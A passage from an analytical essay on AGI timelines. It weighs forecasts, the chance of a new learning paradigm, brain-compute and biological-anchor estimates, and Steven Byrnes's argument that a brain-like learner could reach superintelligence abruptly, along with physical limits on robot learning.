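Some of the forecasters allow for such things by judgement. Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70% chance of this automated coder by January 2030. He cut it to 60% because of unknown factors and other considerations outside the model, while Kokotajlo made no such cut. If Halstead's whole cut reflected the chance that present methods can't get there, and no new route could arrive by then, it would imply $n = 1 - 60/70$, or about 14%. Halstead had several other concerns in mind, so his actual $n$ was probably lower.

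These forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought that a more advanced system, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the group gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

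Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the group has moved a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also discusses Patel's recent change of mind. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that he expected AGI in "the next decade or two", but he now expects it sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, and its expert panel gives a much later median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. By contrast, Lee points out, the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts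 "AGI 2027" without defining the term.

The panel's question covers any method, so each expert's answer already includes a judgement about new routes. The same is true of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts and asks when someone will announce a general AI system, however they built it.

| Forecast | What should happen | When | Treatment of new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Extrapolates present methods, with adjustments by judgement |
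| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Expects missing abilities to be solved in time |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats top professionals at most non-physical work | Median 2050 | Any method counts |

The AI Futures figure is close to $A$, so a reader who thinks present methods might fail has to allow for $n$ and $B$. The institute's figure, however, is already an estimate of $P$, so adjusting it for Monty or Flourish would count the same possibility twice, unless the reader knows something the experts didn't.

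### Could a new paradigm arrive in time?

Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who think AGI must be far away because language models can't reach it. He argues that a new type of AI would almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain does, and probably deep learning. If so, the missing idea might be no bigger than the transformer, which researchers invented nine years ago.

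To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. A common version gives the chance that the next big advance comes within $k$ years as

$$\frac{k}{t+k}$$

For an advance as large as the transformer, $t$ is 9, so the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For one as large as deep learning, $t$ is about 16, so the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that people waiting for a new paradigm should still take the early 2030s seriously.

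The rule is crude, but it is a useful check on overconfidence in either direction. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network on Alexander's list, a forecaster using the rule would have given even odds of another such advance by 1985. The next one he lists is modern deep learning, in 2010. Alexander replies to similar worries that AI now has far more researchers, who may soon have AI to help them. That is a good reason to expect a shorter wait than the rule would have suggested in the 1970s.

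A bigger problem is that the rule estimates the chance of an advance of a certain size, which might not be the advance needed. It gives a 53% chance of one as important as the transformer within ten years. If only half of such advances would supply the missing kind of learning, $B$ would be about 26%. That figure covers any new paradigm, so the chance that the advance will come from the theory of the cortical column is lower.

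Alexander's second argument, which doesn't depend on the rule, is that AI companies have little reason to bet on something new while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects the companies would spend a few confused months trying the ideas already available. The most promising one would then carry on from where language models had left off, using all the existing data centres. In the formula, $B$ would therefore jump if present methods stalled.

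A new method that improves language models could build on everything they have learned, but a learner that starts without human text would have to begin with much simpler things. Monty, for example, couldn't use a language model's knowledge without a new way to represent it. One reader of the essay argued that nobody will employ an early version that needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn a job that a person learns from five or ten, even if it learns continually.

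Other readers argued that the question matters less than it seems, because AI could transform the economy while still unable to do a few things. They may well be right, but whether AI could do that is a separate question from when general learning systems will arrive.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One reason to doubt that a far better way to learn exists is that, with so much money at stake, someone should have found it by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare, because when a technology could make people very rich, they usually find its parts early and improve them gradually. But he lists exceptions that people could have invented much sooner, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025.

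These examples don't help him much, because improving suitcases never attracted billions of dollars a year. His comparison with mathematics is better. The Riemann hypothesis has been famous for more than a century and carries a million-dollar prize, and nobody knows whether its proof, if one exists, will be short. Byrnes also mentions the study of cause and effect, where researchers were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. This is a real case of many clever people missing an elegant idea, though they had less to gain from finding it.

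His main answer is that the human cortex proves that an undiscovered learning algorithm exists. People have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out what the cortex does and have produced dozens of incompatible theories. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation with human abilities, and nobody has come close to building one.

The cortex shows that a general learner is possible, but it doesn't rule out present methods becoming one. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that machine learning might already do much of what the cortex does, in a form neuroscientists don't recognise. The commenter also noted that several other designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, as though they had all reached the same limit. Another commenter replied that the limit might come from the general approach these designs share.

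Knowing that a second route exists also wouldn't tell us when someone will find it. One reader found Byrnes's scepticism about language models reassuring, because neuroscience is an old field that might need many more decades. The long reply to Byrnes makes a similar point about engineering. Its writer could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, but researchers still took many years to develop it. The objection that someone would already have found a second route is therefore mainly a reason to keep $B$ low, and has little bearing on $n$.

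Monty's design and code are public, so a large company could cheaply test whether they provide most of what general learning requires. No large company has announced that it is building on Monty. This is only weak evidence against it, because companies that are doing well with language models may not have looked closely.

### Signs that should change the forecast

The table lists observations that would help settle these disputes. The thresholds are matters of judgement, but setting them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

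| Sign | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that builds up over time | In a month of unfamiliar games, a model needs half as many actions on the last 20 as on the first 20, and is still improving | Lowers $n$ a lot |
| The linear algebra experiment | A model trained without the subject reads textbooks, then solves half of the new problems that a good student can | Lowers $n$ a lot. Under 10% raises it |
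| A private programming language | An AI works as well as the inventor in a complicated language that nobody has published | Lowers $n$ |
| Length of real tasks at AI companies, at 80% success | Doubles every six months throughout 2027 | Lowers $n$. Less than one doubling in the year raises it |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by less than 5 points a year for two years, although companies spend more on training | Raises $n$ |
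| Superhuman AI researcher | None by the end of 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Raises $n$ |
| Monty without labels | Learns all 77 objects in mixed order with noise, averages no more than 1.1 models per object and 1.1 objects per model, and an outside group repeats the result | Raises $B$ slightly |
| Abstract learning | The same learning module works out missing relations in a new family, without special parts or supplied coordinates | Raises $B$ a lot |
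| Money from a leading AI company | At least a tenth of its research computing goes to a learner that doesn't start from human text | Raises $B$ for new methods in general |

The first two tests bear most directly on the disagreement. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes predicts that a model would fail the linear algebra experiment even if it could read the original inventors' notes. The test with a private programming language, which would be much cheaper to run than the linear algebra experiment, comes from his interview with Liron. He guessed that he would beat an AI coding agent at it but said he wasn't certain. The threshold for the superhuman AI researcher follows Mowshowitz, who would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

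Bayes' rule gives the new value of $n$ after an observation. Suppose that $n$ is 0.3, so the odds that present methods can't work are 3 to 7. If an observation is twice as likely when they can't work as when they can, the odds become 6 to 7 and $n$ rises to 0.46. With $A = 0.6$ and $B = 0.1$, the forecast falls from 0.478 to 0.39. If the observation is instead half as likely when they can't work, $n$ falls from 0.3 to 0.18 and the forecast rises from 0.478 to 0.54.

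Some signs affect more than one number. If real tasks stopped getting longer, $A$ should fall as well, because progress would be slower even if present methods could eventually succeed. $B$ might then rise as companies looked for alternatives. Signs about $B$ will probably take longer to appear, because Monty must learn objects without labels before anyone can fairly test it on families.

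## How much computing power a brain-like learner would need, and how suddenly it could arrive

The new route's chance of success, $B$ in the forecast formula, depends partly on hardware. If a brain-like learner needs a bigger computer than anyone can build, it will have to wait for better chips. If existing computers are big enough, it could arrive as soon as someone finds the right algorithm, perhaps with little warning.

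### How much computing a brain does

Neurons don't do arithmetic on real numbers, so researchers ask how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks equally well. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- *Count the signals.* Estimate how many signals pass between neurons each second and how much arithmetic it takes to imitate each one.
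- *Scale up from a part.* Take a part of the brain whose job software can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- *Use the energy supply.* Work out the most computing that the brain's power could pay for.
- *Measure the communication.* Use the amount of information that moves around the brain as a guide to how much it computes.

Carlsmith relies mainly on counting signals. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and a signal reaches each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

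$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \qquad\qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}$$

He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at under 10%.

The energy method gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. If each FLOP's worth of useful work erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

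All these figures could be wrong by a wide margin, because neuroscientists don't know what most neural circuits compute. Carlsmith points out that a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has existed since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. The figures are also estimates of how much computing power would probably be enough, and a machine that worked differently from the brain might need less.

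### The cost of an upbringing

At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a human brain would use about $10^{24}$ FLOP by age 30, which is about $10^9$ seconds. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 times as much. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Brain's computing per second | Upbringing | Compared with training Grok 4 |
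|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | 50,000 times less |
| $10^{15}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 500 times less |
| $10^{17}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 5 times less |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | $10^{30}$ FLOP | 2,000 times more |

Only the last row, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, is out of reach. In a reply to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter put the price of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at about $200,000, which would make a $10^{24}$ FLOP upbringing cost less than $700,000. On these figures, AI companies already have enough hardware to run the brain's learning algorithm, but they don't have the algorithm.

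### What the calculation leaves out

That conclusion needs some qualification, because a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution supplied the learning rule, the plan of the wiring and the drives that direct attention. These instructions must be compact, since the whole human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, but even a short program can take a very long search to find. Dupoux and colleagues think artificial evolution would need more than one million simulated upbringings to find a good controller. Simulating one million would take $10^{30}$ FLOP, or 2,000 times the computing that went into Grok 4. Engineers might avoid most of this by copying the brain, simulating much shorter lives or working out the design by reasoning, but if they can't, hardware is still an obstacle.

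Failed experiments also use computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final training runs of released models. Searching for an unknown algorithm could be more wasteful. A thousand full-length failures would take $10^{27}$ FLOP and cost about $670 million at the commenter's price, more than Flourish has raised. Researchers would abandon most bad ideas long before completing a full run, so the actual cost should be much lower. A large AI company could afford it more easily than a start-up.

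Ordinary chips are also a poor match for the brain's wiring. A synapse stores information in the same place where it processes signals, while a computer moves numbers between memory and processor. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming adequate memory and communication. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

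A brain-like system that stored just one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, can do around $10^{15}$ low-precision FLOP per second but has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. One chip could do the arithmetic, but it would take 1,250 to hold the synapses. Those chips would have to exchange signals constantly and would draw close to a megawatt, far above Flourish's target of 20 to 50 watts. The largest data centre Epoch AI lists, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, could meet these requirements, but a small laboratory would struggle to.

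The hardware to run a brain-like learner probably exists, at least in large data centres. It is much less certain that there is enough hardware to find the algorithm, because nobody knows how much trial and error that will take.

### Turning computing power into a date

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her method had four steps:

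1. *Choose the anchors.* Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses at the computing needed for training. The smallest was a human upbringing. The largest was all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution, which is more than $10^{40}$ FLOP.
2. *Weight them.* She combined the guesses, giving more weight to those she found more plausible.
3. *Project the supply.* She estimated how fast companies' spending would grow, how fast chips would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would make each FLOP go further. The product of these is the growth in "effective compute".
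4. *Find the crossing point.* The forecast date is when supply reaches the requirement.

Between the two extremes, Cotra considered neural networks that compute about as much per second as a brain but need far more experience than a person does. The computing power needed to train them depends on the time horizon, which is roughly how long a network has to act before it learns whether it did well. If that feedback takes a day instead of a second, training needs 86,400 times as much computing power.

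If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{FLOP needed} / \text{FLOP available})}{\log g}$$

In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3 in 2020. With $g$ at about 2.5, the formula gives 30 years, which means 2050. Cotra's full calculation gave a 50% chance by 2052.

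Alexander says Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, but they have since improved by about 200% a year. Her main evidence was a single study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a harder and broader goal. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve.

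Alexander takes his corrected figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data. In these figures, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, which cuts the 30-year wait to about 12 years. When Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander writes that Cotra had expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, but this looks like a slip, because 3.6 is also his figure for the growth in hardware alone and would have put the date near 2042.

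Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the more basic objection that the anchors had little to do with how AI would be built. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change has happened so far. Critics of his retrospective say that reasoning models, which give better answers by computing for longer, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. But these models still build on networks trained in the old way, so they fit Cotra's framework better than a brain-like learner would.

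The most relevant anchor for a brain-like learner is the human upbringing, because the method is supposed to learn from as little experience as a person does. AI companies passed that anchor's $10^{24}$ FLOP years ago without producing such a learner. The anchor is therefore little help in predicting the date unless someone has an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Cotra's growth rates can't predict when someone will have one, because they measure steady improvement in methods that already work.

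### Why Monty's saving doesn't carry over

Monty used 528 million times less computation than a pretrained transformer, but applying that ratio to general learning gives absurd results. Dividing the computation in a human upbringing by 528 million leaves $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, or about two seconds of brain activity. The same division would reduce Grok 4's training to less than three hours on one gaming graphics card.

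The ratio comes from one narrow task and mostly reflects the computation used to pretrain the transformer. Nobody has an equivalent of Monty's built-in geometry for language or social life. If the advantage applied to learning in general, it would persist as both systems learned more kinds of things, including some their designers hadn't prepared them for. To test this, researchers would need to measure the total computation each system had used after learning ten such domains, then after a hundred. Monty has results in only one domain, which isn't enough to show a trend.

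### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects the last stage to take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. His argument has four main steps:

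1. *The early stages will look unimpressive.* A brain-like learner has to build its own understanding instead of imitating human text, so few people will notice it until it can do something language models can't.
2. *Reaching that point is most of the work.* Anything that could stop the method from surpassing people would probably also have stopped it from using language or doing original intellectual work.
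3. *Improvement is then easy.* Developers can add more simulated neurons, run them faster, make copies and merge what the copies have learned.
4. *Hardware won't slow it down.* Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train it.

He compares this to AlphaZero, which also started without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any person took little extra work.

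Byrnes estimates that training would take 1,000 times less compute than training language models did in 2022. If the comparison is with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, this is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A brain would reach that total in about 30 years at $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A card that does $10^{14}$ FLOP per second would need more than six years, so finishing in the couple of weeks Byrnes expects would take about 170 cards working in parallel. A single card also has far too little memory to hold a number for every synapse, so his estimate requires a machine that does what the brain does with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses.

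Many people who expect rapid change think that AI will speed up AI research, but Byrnes's argument doesn't need this. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *AI 2027* predicts that recalcitrance will rise, but that effort will grow even faster as AI systems do the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the right method exists, so a small team could make rapid progress without help from AI.

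If he is right, outsiders would have little time to react. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system. The developers might reach superintelligence while still testing the system, before releasing any product. He thinks that even a careful group with a large lead could slow the process by months at best.

### The case for a slower course

Byrnes considers an objection, in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that developers could use speed, size and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level. That would leave no large reserve of easy improvements. Byrnes replies that something has to set the pace of a gradual rise, and he can't think of a bottleneck that would allow impressive results and then hold the system back for years.

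The computing estimates strengthen Christiano's objection. If a human upbringing takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, a company that can afford $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could train a learner 500 times less efficient than the brain. Large companies could therefore build a crude working version long before anyone perfected one that fits on a gaming card. The crude version would be expensive and conspicuous enough to give some warning. But later researchers would still have room to improve its efficiency 500-fold by matching the brain, so progress over the following years could be very fast. This assumes that extra computing can compensate for a poor algorithm, which it may not do if the algorithm is missing something essential.

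Other replies to Byrnes's post doubt that there is one simple secret to find. One commenter thinks he underestimates how much detail the brain's algorithm contains. If so, developers might add its parts one at a time, each bringing a modest gain. Byrnes expects the details to come quickly once someone has the main idea, because neuroscientists have already described them in some 100,000 papers. But those papers contradict one another in places and mostly describe what neurons do, so turning them into working code could take longer than he suggests.

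Another commenter hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well", so that people can watch them improve and take the danger seriously. Monty's error-prone learning without labels is a small example of this, but Monty is so far from the threshold Byrnes has in mind that its slow progress can't show what would happen after a system crossed that threshold.

The comparison with AlphaZero is also weaker than it looks, because a computer can play a game of Go in seconds and always determine who won. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system, trained on about five million games. A system learning to run a business could not repeat the task that many times to find out which decisions were good.

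Part of Byrnes's prediction still holds despite these objections. Once a working algorithm exists, companies could run it on hardware they already own. That one data centre has computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100s, enough to do the arithmetic for about 700,000 brains. If each copy learned separately and stored one byte per synapse, 700,000 H100s would have enough memory for only about 560 copies. Even 560 copies would be a large research staff working around the clock. A jump within months is possible, but a few years of visible, uneven progress seems more likely, because the first versions will probably be inefficient and will have to learn partly from the physical world.

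### What faster computers can't speed up

A faster computer can shorten the time a system takes to read, plan or update its memory. But a robot that learns by handling things still has to wait for each physical result, such as a dropped cup hitting the floor.

Pooling experience from many robots partly overcomes this limit. A thousand robots working day and night would gather $10^9$ seconds of experience in less than 12 days. Monty's way of storing objects should suit pooling well, because one robot could learn the front of a mug and another the back, and a program could then align the two models and combine their points.

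But some lessons depend on earlier ones. A robot has to learn to hold a jug before it can learn to pour from it, and a thousand beginners would mostly repeat one another's mistakes. If a share $s$ of the learning has to happen in order and $N$ robots can divide up the rest, the process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers apply to computers that split a task between them. With 1,000 robots and $s$ at 5%, 30 years of experience would take about a year and a half. At 1%, it would take four months. Nobody knows the right value of $s$ for a general learner.

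Robots' actual experience is still limited. The recordings used for RoboJEPA add up to about 1.7 years of continuous activity. V-JEPA 2 trained on at least 114 years of video, but it couldn't act on anything in the videos.

Simulation relaxes the limit further, because a program can run many virtual kitchens at once and faster than real time. This works best for things whose behavior engineers already know how to model, such as rigid objects and simple joints. Cloth, food and people are harder to simulate, and a learner may pick up habits that work only because the simulator is wrong. It would then need real practice to correct them.

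Byrnes has a good reply for many skills. A person who tries a new remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. A machine that learned as efficiently could do the same, and its copies could share what it learned. But that person already has decades of experience with a body, so the example applies more to a mature learner than to a new one.

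The delay would also vary by field. A computer can check a proof or run code almost at once, so a brain-like system could improve at mathematics and programming about as fast as its hardware allowed. It would improve more slowly at medicine, where a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks takes years because researchers have to wait to see which patients have one.
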